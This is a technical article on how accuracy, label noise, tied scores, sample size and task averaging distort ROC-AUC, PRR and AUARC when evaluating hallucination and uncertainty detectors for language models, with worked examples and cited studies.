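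The cut-off can also depend on the error rate. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tests detectors on models that process speech. It computes PRR over the first 10% of the rejection curve for one dataset, VoxPopuli, and the first 30% for another, CallHome, to reflect the share of hallucinations in each. This choice seems natural because a perfect detector would need to reject about that many answers, but it makes scores from the two datasets less comparable. With right-or-wrong labels, our original detector would have a PRR of 0.17 when the error rate and cut-off are both 10%, and 0.375 when both are 30%. Its PRR@50 would be about 0.39 and 0.40 at those two error rates.

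The effect of the error rate is harder to isolate in real results. Liu and colleagues had four copies of Gemma-3-12B write short programs together and used the final copy's stated confidence as the uncertainty score. When the copies worked in a chain, this score had a ROC-AUC of 0.684 and a PRR of 0.277. When three specialists reported to a summarizer, the ROC-AUC was almost the same at 0.682, but the PRR was 0.382. The two arrangements may have had different error rates, but our example suggests that the rates would have to differ by tens of percentage points to explain the whole gap in PRR. Differences in where the errors ranked probably account for much of it.

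### Error rates near 0% and 100%

Neither measure is defined when the error rate is 0% or 100%. ROC-AUC has no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and PRR is zero divided by zero. Near these extremes, even a perfect detector does little better than random rejection, so the denominator of PRR is small.

Over the full range of rejection rates, the perfect detector's average gain in accuracy is (1 − e) ln(1/(1 − e)), where e is the error rate. This gain peaks at 0.37, at an error rate of about 63%. It is 0.35 at 50%, 0.046 at 99%, and only 0.010 at 1%. Because PRR divides a detector's gain by the perfect detector's gain, raising average accuracy by another 0.001 raises PRR by 0.003 at an error rate of 50% but by 0.10 at 1%.

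A high PRR@50 can also be almost meaningless in practice when the error rate is high. At a 99% error rate, our detector's PRR@50 is 0.66, but after it rejects half the answers, 98.3% of the rest are still wrong. Even with a perfect detector, 98% would be wrong. Error rates this high are unusual, but MedGemma-4B got 76.5% of its answers wrong in the endoscopy tests, so a hard benchmark can come fairly close.

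The excess AURC also depends on accuracy. It subtracts a perfect detector's AURC from the detector's own, instead of dividing by the perfect detector's gain. Traub and colleagues explain that later studies found this dependence, although researchers had hoped the subtraction would leave a pure measure of ranking. For our detector, the excess AURC is 0.054 at an error rate of 10%, 0.219 at 50% and 0.232 at 80%.

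### Graded errors

The claim of independence also fails for replacement PRR when errors differ in size, as they did in Malinin and Gales's own tests on translation and speech.

Two of the five grades in the earlier example are wrong. One is off by one point and the other by three, and the larger error has the lower uncertainty. Replacement PRR is 0.286. If we replace each right grade with ten copies of itself, the error rate falls from 40% to 6.25% and PRR rises to 0.475, even though every grade keeps the same uncertainty score.

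The reason is that graded PRR also compares the two wrong grades with each other. To compute PRR, we can add up the differences in error size for all pairs in the correct order, subtract those for all pairs in the wrong order, and divide by the total for all pairs. Without the copies, PRR is (9 − 5)/14. The pair of wrong grades is out of order and accounts for 2 of the 14 points. With the copies, it still accounts for 2 points, but the total is 122, so its effect nearly disappears. This problem doesn't arise if every answer is either right or wrong, because two wrong answers then have the same error size and their order doesn't matter.

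### Comparing two language models

So far, we have changed the error rate without changing how the detector scores right and wrong answers. Switching to a different language model usually changes both. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that ROC-AUC can measure how well we detect a single model's errors but can't compare models directly. Each model gets different questions wrong, so "every model induces its own binary classification problem". We can usually compare models on detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the same inputs are unfamiliar for every model.

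A detector can score worse when its model improves. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Its detector ranks 200 of these errors above every right answer and mixes the other 100 randomly among the right answers. The detector's ROC-AUC is (200 × 1 + 100 × 0.5)/300 = 0.83.

A new model correctly answers the 200 questions on which the old model's errors were easy to detect, but it still makes the 100 hidden errors, which are again mixed randomly among the right answers. Its ROC-AUC is 0.50 and its PRR is zero, so if we chose between the models by ROC-AUC, we would choose the old one. Yet the new model has a lower error rate at every coverage. It averages 10% however many questions it answers, while the old model averages at least 12.5%, even after it rejects its 200 obvious errors.

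This example supports the objection, but I would not conclude that all such comparisons are wrong. A ROC-AUC of 0.50 correctly measures how well the new model's scores separate its own errors from its right answers. But we can't tell from it which model to use, or whether the method that produced the scores has become worse.

### Should accuracy count?

Researchers who study uncertainty often want to measure ranking separately from accuracy. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compares 484 image classifiers with widely differing accuracies. It favours ROC-AUC partly because it can "normalize" these differences, which make other measures less useful. By measures like ROC-AUC, the ViT family was better at estimating uncertainty and the EfficientNet-V2 family was worse. A measure that mixed in accuracy would have made it hard to tell whether a model ranked its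 errors well or just made few of them.

The opposing view, which Traub and colleagues take from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), is that accuracy and ranking should count together. The choice of confidence score often affects the classifier too, so a score that ranks errors better may come with a classifier that makes more of them.

*PredictaBoard* (2025) applies the combined approach to language models by evaluating each model together with an "assessor" that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Its measures include AUARC and the share of questions that the pair can accept while keeping errors below 5%, 10% or 20%.

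The table compares three such pairs on 1,000 questions. The imperfect detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

| | 60% accurate, perfect detector | 95% accurate, perfect detector | 95% accurate, imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Full-range PRR | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| AUARC | 0.906 | 0.999 | 0.971 |
| Answers kept with at most 5% errors | 631 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
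| Answers kept with at most 1% errors | 606 | 959 | Not reliably possible |

With a perfect detector, ROC-AUC and PRR are both 1, whether the model is 60% or 95% accurate. But to eliminate all errors from 1,000 answers, the 60%-accurate model must reject 400, while the 95%-accurate model must reject only 50.

Comparing the 60%-accurate model with the last pair is harder. If 5% errors are acceptable, the 95%-accurate model can answer everything without using its detector. If at most 1% are acceptable, the 60%-accurate model is the better choice, because the other model's imperfect detector leaves 20 errors among 780 unflagged answers, or 2.6%. Rejecting more of those answers won't reliably lower that rate, since their order is random. AUARC is higher for the 95%-accurate model whatever error rate is acceptable, because it averages over all rejection rates.

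The combined approach is therefore right for choosing a system, preferably with a stated limit on errors, but it is much less informative about detectors. A 95%-accurate model with random uncertainty scores has an AUARC of 0.95, higher than that of the 60%-accurate model with a perfect detector.

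## How far can labels, ties and small samples move a score?

A different labeller, a different rule for tied scores or a few unusual wrong answers can each change ROC-AUC or PRR by more than the gap between two good detectors. In one set of tests, picking a favourable labeller raised a detector's share of top-three rankings across settings from 13% to 50%. A detector that gives every answer the same score is useless and should have a PRR of 0, but one common way to draw the accuracy curve gives it a PRR of about 0.60.

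### Random mistakes in the labels

So far, we have treated the correctness labels as true, but the programs and language models that assign them make mistakes.

Suppose that the labeller reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. Some pairs that should contain one wrong and one right answer then contain two of the same kind, and the detector puts those in order only half the time. This pulls the measured ROC-AUC towards 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for the effect, which simplifies to

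measured ROC-AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1),

where A is the true ROC-AUC, a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. The table applies it to a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.80.

| True error rate | Share of "wrong" labels that are correct (b) | Measured ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.770 |
| 30% | 89% | 0.761 |
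| 10% | 68% | 0.702 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.548 |

At an error rate of 1%, most of the answers labelled wrong are right answers that the labeller misjudged. ROC-AUC is therefore independent of the error rate only if the labels are correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, A(1 − 2p) + p, where A is the ROC-AUC with correct labels and p is the share of reversed labels. The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it gives 0.77 in every row and greatly understates how much mislabelling lowers ROC-AUC when wrong answers are rare.

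Random labelling mistakes don't favour any detector on average, because a and b don't depend on the uncertainty scores. At a labelling error rate of 10%, detectors with true ROC-AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would have measured ROC-AUCs of 0.702 and 0.668. The order is the same, but the gap is a third smaller and so harder to detect.

Reversed labels also shrink full-range PRR, in the retained-answer form used throughout this section, by the same factor for every detector. With 5% of labels reversed and a true error rate of 10%, a PRR of 0.50 would fall to about 0.33. The detector's gain over random rejection shrinks by a tenth, while the perfect detector's gain grows because more answers are now labelled wrong.

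These results are averages over many possible sets of labelling mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that in a single test, the mistakes can help one detector and hurt another. Full-range PRR is especially sensitive to this, because labelling one right answer as wrong lowers the score a lot if that answer is ranked among the most confident. In Traub and colleagues' image tests, the most confident predictions counted as errors often involved ambiguous or mislabelled pictures.

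### Mistakes that favour one detector

A labeller's mistakes do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as answer length. In the five-answer example, the uncertainties are 0.9 (wrong), 0.7 (right), 0.6 (wrong), 0.3 (right) and 0.1 (right). Suppose the right answer at 0.7 is a full sentence, and the labeller marks it wrong because it shares too few words with a one-word reference answer. The three answers labelled wrong then have higher uncertainties than the two labelled right, so ROC-AUC rises from 0.833 to 1.

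Suppose a second detector ranks all five answers correctly and gives that sentence the lowest uncertainty. The single bad label lowers the second detector's ROC-AUC from 1 to 0.667 and reverses the order of the two detectors.

Answer length produces this kind of mistake in real tests. Many researchers have labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The usual version, F1, combines the sequence's share of the answer with its share of the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.286. With a cut-off of 0.5, the second answer counts as wrong.

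Uncertainty scores based on whole-answer probability also tend to be higher for longer answers. Santilli and colleagues found an absolute correlation of 0.9 between this score and answer length. Correctness labels from ROUGE-L F1 had correlations with length of −0.5 to −0.7, depending on the cut-off. Long answers that are labelled wrong because of their length therefore inflate the score's measured performance.

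One experiment, across four language models and four question sets, kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the method used to label answers right or wrong. The ranking of the detectors changed substantially. Counting an answer's words or characters was competitive when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

Learned detectors can also pick up the length bias. The scores of a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with answer length, compared with about zero for a probe trained on a language model's verdicts.

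To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 450 questions. Four people compared each answer with the reference answer. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa between each labeller and the four people. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Labeller | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0 |
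| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Language model as judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore, cut-off 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 |

The judge and AlignScore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L recall measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so extra length doesn't lower it. But a model could raise its score by listing several guesses.

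This is good evidence for using a language model as the judge, with two reservations. First, people were told to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference, so a mistaken reference would mislead both them and the judge. Second, a judge can share a bias with a detector that uses the same language model. The same misconception can lead the model to give a wrong answer high confidence and then label it correct.

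A correlation between answer length and errors doesn't always come from flawed labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues used language models as judges and still found length among the three best detectors in 31% of their settings. They suggest that a model tends to write more when it doesn't know the answer. Santilli and colleagues asked models for one brief but complete sentence, which may have removed most of that signal.

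### Choosing a labeller to suit the detector

Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labeller after seeing the results. For each detector, they searched for the labeller and settings that made it look best, then compared the result with a reference that averages over several language-model judges.

| Detector | Share of settings in top three, average of judges | Share in top three, most favourable labeller |
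|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0 | 0.188 |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance | 0.062 | 0.062 |

These increases are close to the largest that selective reporting could produce, and a typical choice of labeller would have a smaller effect. The comparisons may also be slightly unfair, because some of the labellers were probably tested in a different number of settings. Every share in the first column is a whole number of sixteenths, but 0.444 and 0.667 aren't. Even so, the choice of labeller can make a detector that is seldom among the best appear to be among them often.

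Some of the disagreement came from how the standard code for ROUGE-2 and BLEU scores short texts. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word phrases, and BLEU counts shared phrases of up to four words. The code returns zero if either text is shorter than the longest phrase the metric counts. Most reference answers in these datasets are one or two words long, so BLEU would give even an exact copy of them a score of zero.

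Verdicts from language-model judges can also change with the model, the prompt or a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 sets of verdicts per dataset and found that a ROC-AUC based on one randomly chosen judge had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which corresponds to a 95% range of about ±0.08. Part of this variation shifts all detectors' scores in the same direction, so the range overstates the uncertainty about which detector is better.

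They recommend calculating ROC-AUC separately with each judge's labels and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The extra judging cost only around $40 for the whole study because a verdict is only a few tokens long. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can test whether code runs correctly or whether a text obeys a rule, such as a fixed number of words. On a set of writing tasks with such rules, Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked detectors using exact checks and then using judges. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, produced a similar ranking. Under the usual prompt, a judge decides whether an answer means the same as the reference, but two texts can obey the same rule and have nothing else in common.

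### Cut-offs and graded quality

ROC-AUC needs a cut-off to divide graded quality scores into right and wrong answers, and the choice of cut-off can change which detector ranks best. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example, using GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, on 11,322 TriviaQA questions. The negative log-likelihood of the answer looked worse than the other uncertainty scores when the ROUGE-L cut-off was below 0.2. It looked best when the cut-off was above 0.8. Answer length is a likely reason, since only answers almost identical to the short references could pass the higher cut-offs.

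No single cut-off works best on every dataset. Santilli and colleagues measured how well ROUGE-L F1 agreed with human judgements. On TriviaQA, agreement was higher with a cut-off of 0.1 (kappa 0.41–0.47) than with 0.3 (0.07–0.09). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it was higher with 0.3 (0.38–0.48) than with 0.1 (0.10–0.13).

PRR with a graded quality score avoids this choice but keeps any bias in that score. Suppose a model gives four right answers, two of them as "Paris" and two as "The capital of France is Paris". Against the reference answer "Paris", their ROUGE-L scores are 1, 1, 0.286 and 0.286. An uncertainty score that counts words would rank the answers perfectly by quality and have a PRR of 1, even though none of them is wrong.

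Random noise in the quality score also lowers PRR. It leaves the detector's gain unchanged on average but increases the perfect detector's gain, because the perfect detector sorts answers by their noisy scores. As with random label errors, the noise doesn't favour any detector in the long run.

### Tied scores

Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film-review texts as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight distinct confidence values, and it gave 95 for more than half of the texts.

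ROC-AUC gives half credit for ties, but PRR has no such convention. LM-Polygraph's code, for example, sorts the answers by uncertainty with no separate step for ties, so tied answers may stay in their original file order. If a benchmark lists its easier questions first, that order alone can raise or lower PRR.

Another approach is to calculate accuracy only at rejection rates that a threshold can achieve, then interpolate between them. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with a straight line. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next point.

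The ten answers from the comparison of detectors X and Y can show how much this matters. X's errors were at ranks 1, 9 and 10. Suppose X had given the same score to its six most confident answers, one of which is wrong.

| Treatment of the six tied answers | Full-range PRR |
|---|---|
| Sorted, with the wrong answer first | −0.10 |
| Sorted, with the wrong answer last | 0.87 |
| Average over all possible orders | 0.51 |
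| Stepwise interpolation | 0.51 |
| Linear interpolation, ending at 100% accuracy | 0.69 |

The ROC-AUC with half credit for ties is 0.786 in every case. PRR@50 also stays the same, at 0.64, because it only covers rejection rates at which the system keeps all six tied answers. Ties among the less confident answers would affect it.

Merdjanovska and colleagues show that interpolation can reverse a ranking on real data. They averaged AUARC over four classification datasets for five uncertainty scores from Qwen3-32B.

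| Score | AUARC, linear (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) | Answers with one of the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses requested | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
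| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

Agreement among samples fell from first place to last, probably because the curve is set by convention to end at 100% accuracy, when the system rejects everything. If many answers tie for the highest confidence, linear interpolation draws a long line from their actual accuracy up to 100%, as though rejecting some of them would make the rest more accurate.

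An extreme case is a detector that gives every answer the same score. If the model is 70% accurate, linear interpolation draws a line from 70% to 100% accuracy, which gives an AUARC of 0.85 and a PRR of about 0.60. The correct AUARC is 0.70, the same as for random rejection. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, random scores had an AUARC of 0.652, so a constant score would have reached about 0.83 with linear interpolation, higher than all five real scores.

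Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines is correct because it matches half credit for ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues call stepwise interpolation the default for ROC-AUC, but it would not give ties half credit. Accuracy behaves differently because rejecting answers also shrinks the set we calculate it on.

They recommend stepwise interpolation for AUARC, and it is much closer to the truth than linear interpolation. It is exactly right on average for the most confident group, as the example with detector X shows. For other groups, it is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that a system must reject all the tied answers or none.

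On the film reviews, for instance, Qwen3-32B was 97.9% accurate after rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers. The next threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that reaching 98% requires the higher rejection rate. But the figures imply that about 140 answers had the same confidence score, so the second threshold rejected them all together, and that 7 of them were wrong. Rejecting about 23 of the 140 at random would raise accuracy to 98% on average, at a rejection rate of about 26%.

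They break the ties by weighting every possible digit by the probability the model gave it, instead of using a stated "95" directly. This increased the number of distinct values on the film reviews from 8 to 630. Across the four datasets, stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but ROC-AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Some of the AUARC gain therefore probably came from avoiding the stepwise penalty on ties, not from a better ranking.

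For PRR, the simplest fair way to handle ties is to average the result over many random orders of the tied answers. This corresponds to giving tied pairs half credit in ROC-AUC.

### The grid, the endpoint and the baseline

PRR also depends on less visible choices, such as how researchers calculate the areas. This choice affects the full-range PRR in the five-answer example, even though the example has no ties.

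| Calculation | PRR |
|---|---|
| Average the curve's height at the five points | 0.753 |
| Join the five points with straight lines and take the area | 0.710 |
| Add a point with 100% accuracy at full rejection, but keep the random baseline flat | 0.785 |
| Add that point to the random baseline too | 0.753 |

The third calculation inflates every detector's PRR. Even random scores would have a PRR of about 0.13, because the detector's curve ends at 100% and the baseline curve doesn't. The last calculation agrees with the first because all three curves then meet at both ends.

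The differences between these rows almost disappear with 1,000 untied answers. They matter for small tests, and the choice of endpoint matters for a test of any size if many answers tie for the highest confidence. Computing the baseline from one random shuffle, instead of using the model's average accuracy, also adds noise to every PRR that uses it. Papers that report PRRs should therefore also state the range of rejection rates, the treatment of ties, the endpoint and the baseline.

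### A ROC-AUC based on five errors

Even with perfect labels and no ties, a score can be unreliable if the test contains too few right or too few wrong answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small language models. On 50 of the ARC-Challenge science questions, a detector based on agreement among samples had a ROC-AUC of 0.932, but only 5 of the four models' 200 answers were labelled wrong.

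This ROC-AUC is the average of just five numbers, each the share of right answers that one error outranks. A sixth error ranked below every right answer would have lowered it to 0.777.

The five errors also all came from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Cherif could not calculate a ROC-AUC for 18 of the 72 combinations of detector, model and question set, because every answer had the same label. All 18 were on ARC-Challenge and came from six detectors applied to three other models, so those three models made no errors there. On SmolLM2's answers alone, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.778. The pooled figure of 0.932 is higher because SmolLM2's errors ranked above about 98% of the other models' right answers, which may only mean that SmolLM2 is less consistent in general.

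Cherif's labels also probably missed many errors. According to these labels, three models with at most 3 billion parameters answered 50 hard questions without an error. In the earlier comparison of self-checking with token likelihoods, the larger Qwen-7B still got more than a quarter of the remaining ARC-Challenge answers wrong after rejecting its least confident fifth.

Cherif uses 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. A bootstrap draws answers at random from the test, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

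A bootstrap interval for ROC-AUC is not believable with only five errors. A typical resample contains about three of the five, some of them more than once, and about 1 resample in 160 contains none, so its ROC-AUC is undefined. More importantly, a resample can't contain an error that ranks lower than the lowest of the original five. If a quarter of the models' errors rank low, five random errors would still all rank high 24% of the time, and the bootstrap interval would then be narrow and close to 1. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because it adds no new errors.

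### Why the rarer kind of answer limits precision

More right answers in Cherif's sample would hardly have made the ROC-AUC estimate more precise. The table gives the approximate standard error of a ROC-AUC of 0.932, using Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula. The formula assumes a typical shape for the distributions of scores, so the values are rough when there are very few wrong answers.

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error |
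|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 1,995 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.019 |

With 5 errors, the usual interval of two standard errors on either side would run from about 0.78 to above 1, the maximum possible value. Having ten times as many right answers would barely change the standard error, because the extra answers would only locate the same five errors more precisely in the ranking.

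On another of Cherif's question sets, 93% of the answers were wrong. The highest ROC-AUC for any single combination, 0.915, came from one model's 50 answers to these questions. If that model's error rate was close to the average, only three or four of its answers were right. With so few right answers, the result is about as fragile as one based on a few errors, although Cherif suggests that the high error rate helps by providing more errors to detect.

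Full-range PRR is even less stable than ROC-AUC when there are few errors. With 5 errors among 200 answers, moving one error from the middle of the ranking to the most confident position lowers ROC-AUC by about 0.10 and full-range PRR by about 1.05, which is more than the difference in PRR between a perfect detector and a random one. PRR@50 doesn't change, because the error stays in the more confident half.

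### Comparing two detectors on the same questions

Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to tell which of two detectors is better when both scored the same answers. A ROC-AUC of 0.70 on 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, has a standard error of about 0.019. If a second detector scores 0.73, the two intervals overlap. But a test with unusually hard errors would probably have lowered both scores, so the difference between them is probably less uncertain than the overlap suggests.

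A paired bootstrap uses this fact.

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the test, with replacement.
2. Calculate both detectors' scores on the answers to those questions, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If the interval excludes zero, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. For example, if the two ROC-AUCs have a correlation of 0.8 across resamples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.012, and the interval for the gap of 0.03 runs from about 0.007 to 0.053. Treating the detectors as if they had been tested on different questions would raise the standard error to 0.027, and the interval would run from −0.022 to 0.082.

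The same method works for PRR, as long as we recalculate the random and perfect areas in every resample. It also works for a detector that changes the answers, such as majority voting, because the questions still match. If several models answer each question, as in HalluScan, we should draw questions with all their answers, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for the variation between judges that Ielanskyi and colleagues measured. We can include that variation by also picking a judge at random for each resample. A bias that all the judges share will be in every resample, so the interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong value. If we tested twenty detectors and compare only the winner with an older method, the interval will also be too favourable to the winner, because part of its lead is probably luck. We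 can fix this by comparing the two on a new set of questions.

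## What does an average over different tasks mean?

Researchers who test a detector on several tasks usually calculate ROC-AUC or PRR on each task separately and report the unweighted mean, or task average. This tells us how the detector scores on a typical task, as long as the tasks resemble the ones where people will use it. It doesn't tell us how many errors the detector would remove overall, and it can hide a task on which the detector does worse than random. ("PRR" again means the retained-answer form.)

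Suppose we pick a task at random, then pick one wrong and one right answer from it at random. The mean ROC-AUC is the chance that the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. The mean PRR is the expected share of the possible gain that the detector achieves on a task picked at random. Both means give small and large tasks equal weight.

This choice of weights can change which detector has the highest average. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested detectors on UNO-Bench, a set of questions about sound and pictures. The table shows their ROC-AUCs for answers from MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model. We added the last column, an average that weights each task by its number of questions.

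| Detector | Audio (1,000 questions) | Audio and vision, multiple choice (1,000) | Audio and vision, open answers (250) | Vision (1,480) | Task average | Weighted by questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reasoning score | 0.737 | 0.551 | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.661 |
| UMPIRE (internal states) | 0.751 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.677 |
| Self-probing (stated confidence) | 0.694 | 0.633 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.656 | 0.675 |

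The first detector, developed by Ghinassi and colleagues, uses several scores for how coherent a model's reasoning is and how well it fits the sound or pictures. It has the highest task average because it does well on the open answers, which are 7% of the questions but a quarter of the task average. It ranks last of the three detectors when each task is weighted by its number of questions. Weighting the tasks equally suits someone who cares equally about all four kinds of question. Weighting by number of questions is right only if a system's users ask the four kinds in the same proportions as they appear in the benchmark, which would be a coincidence.

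### An average of ratios

Mean PRR has a further problem because it averages ratios with different denominators. Each denominator is a perfect detector's gain in accuracy, averaged over all rejection rates, which equals −(1 − e) ln(1 − e) when the model's error rate is e. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong on one task and 40% on another, this gain is 4.9 percentage points on the first task and 30.6 on the second.

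| | Easy task (5% errors) | Hard task (40% errors) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector, gain in points | 4.9 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Detector S, PRR | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Detector S, gain in points | 3.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Detector T, PRR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Detector T, gain in points | 2.2 | 13.8 | 8.0 |

Detector S has the higher mean PRR, 0.50, but it achieves only 5.0/17.8, or 28%, of the total possible gain, while detector T achieves 45%. This is because S has a high PRR on tasks where there is little to gain and a low PRR on tasks where there is a lot.

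The 0.50 is the right figure for someone who wants to know how well a method tends to rank answers on a new task, and who has no reason to care more about tasks with many errors. The 28% is the right figure for a company that runs both tasks with equal traffic, rejects the same share of answers on each, and wants to know how much of the achievable improvement it gets. If the easy task had ten times as many questions as the hard one, the figure would be 57%, so the company needs to use its own traffic. (A company that puts answers from both tasks into one queue and rejects the most uncertain has a different problem, because the scores then have to be comparable between tasks.)

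Mean ROC-AUC involves a similar choice of how to weight tasks. If two tasks have the same number of questions, the one with 40% wrong answers has about five times as many pairs of right and wrong answers as the one with 5%. If a detector's ROC-AUC is 0.60 on the first task and 0.90 on the second, the mean over tasks is 0.75, but the detector gives the wrong answer the higher uncertainty in only 65% of all within-task pairs.

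### Tasks with different quality measures

In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues measure quality by accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They use AlignScore for TriviaQA and for CoQA, a set of questions about a passage of text. They then average the four PRRs. *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) does the same with PRR@50, and uses COMET for translations and AlignScore for summaries.

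PRR has no units, so we can average these numbers even though the gains behind them aren't directly comparable. In the example with 5% and 40% errors, we could add the gains because both were in points of accuracy. To add the gains for trivia and translation, we would have to decide how many points of COMET are worth one more right answer per hundred. When we average PRR instead, we treat the whole possible gain on each task as equally valuable.

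When two detectors score the same answers, the one with the higher mean PRR achieved a larger share of the possible gain on average, with the gain on each task defined by that task's own quality measure. The mean doesn't measure the share of errors a user would avoid. If a detector has a higher PRR on trivia than on translation, we can't conclude that it works better on trivia, because the translation measure may just be noisier.

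Even the modest claim depends on which measure the researchers chose for each task. Vashurin and colleagues scored the LM-Polygraph translations with both COMET and AlignScore. No method clearly won by COMET. SAR, which weights token probabilities by relevance, was best for one language model, and basic token-probability scores were best for the other. By AlignScore, the clear winners were detectors that use a language-inference program to check whether sampled translations imply or contradict one another. AlignScore works in a similar way, so it may share some of these detectors' mistakes.

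The effect was larger for summaries, where most token-probability scores had PRRs near or below zero. Conditional PMI, which compares an output's probability with and without the source text, was an exception. It was far better than every other detector when ROUGE-L was the quality measure, but Vashurin and colleagues suspect that this result comes from a flaw in ROUGE-L. Including the result in a mean would raise conditional PMI's average even if the flaw caused it.

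### When one task decides the mean

*CoCoA* shows how much a single task can affect a mean. Its method multiplies a token-based uncertainty score by how much the answer differs in meaning from other sampled answers. The table shows PRR@50 for Falcon 3 7B when the system sampled several answers and returned the one with the highest probability. We calculated the last column.

| Uncertainty score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean of four | Mean without GSM8K |
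|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | 0.369 | 0.638 | 0.540 | −0.175 | 0.343 | 0.516 |
| Perplexity | 0.353 | 0.614 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.502 |
| Whole-answer probability × difference | 0.428 | 0.659 | 0.530 | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.539 |
| Perplexity × difference | 0.415 | 0.644 | 0.530 | 1.000 | 0.647 | 0.530 |

Averaged over the four tasks, perplexity is much better than whole-answer probability. But it is better only on GSM8K, and averaged over the other three tasks it is slightly worse. The same is true of the two combined scores. Leaving out GSM8K also reverses both rankings for the other two language models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

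The GSM8K result probably comes from how the system chose its answers. Falcon got 77.6% of these maths problems right when it wrote the most likely token at each step, but only 20.5% when the system returned the most probable of several samples. Long solutions have low total probability, so choosing the most probable sample probably favoured short, incomplete ones. Whole-answer probability would then give those bad solutions high confidence scores, while perplexity, which averages over tokens, would not.

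Although perplexity scored 1.000, about 59% of the answers in the kept half were wrong, because 79.5% of all answers were wrong.

When Falcon instead generated the most likely token at each step, whole-answer probability had the higher mean (0.475 against 0.456). The full table shows that most of this change comes from one task, but someone reading only the means would conclude that the better score for question answering depends on how the model generates text.

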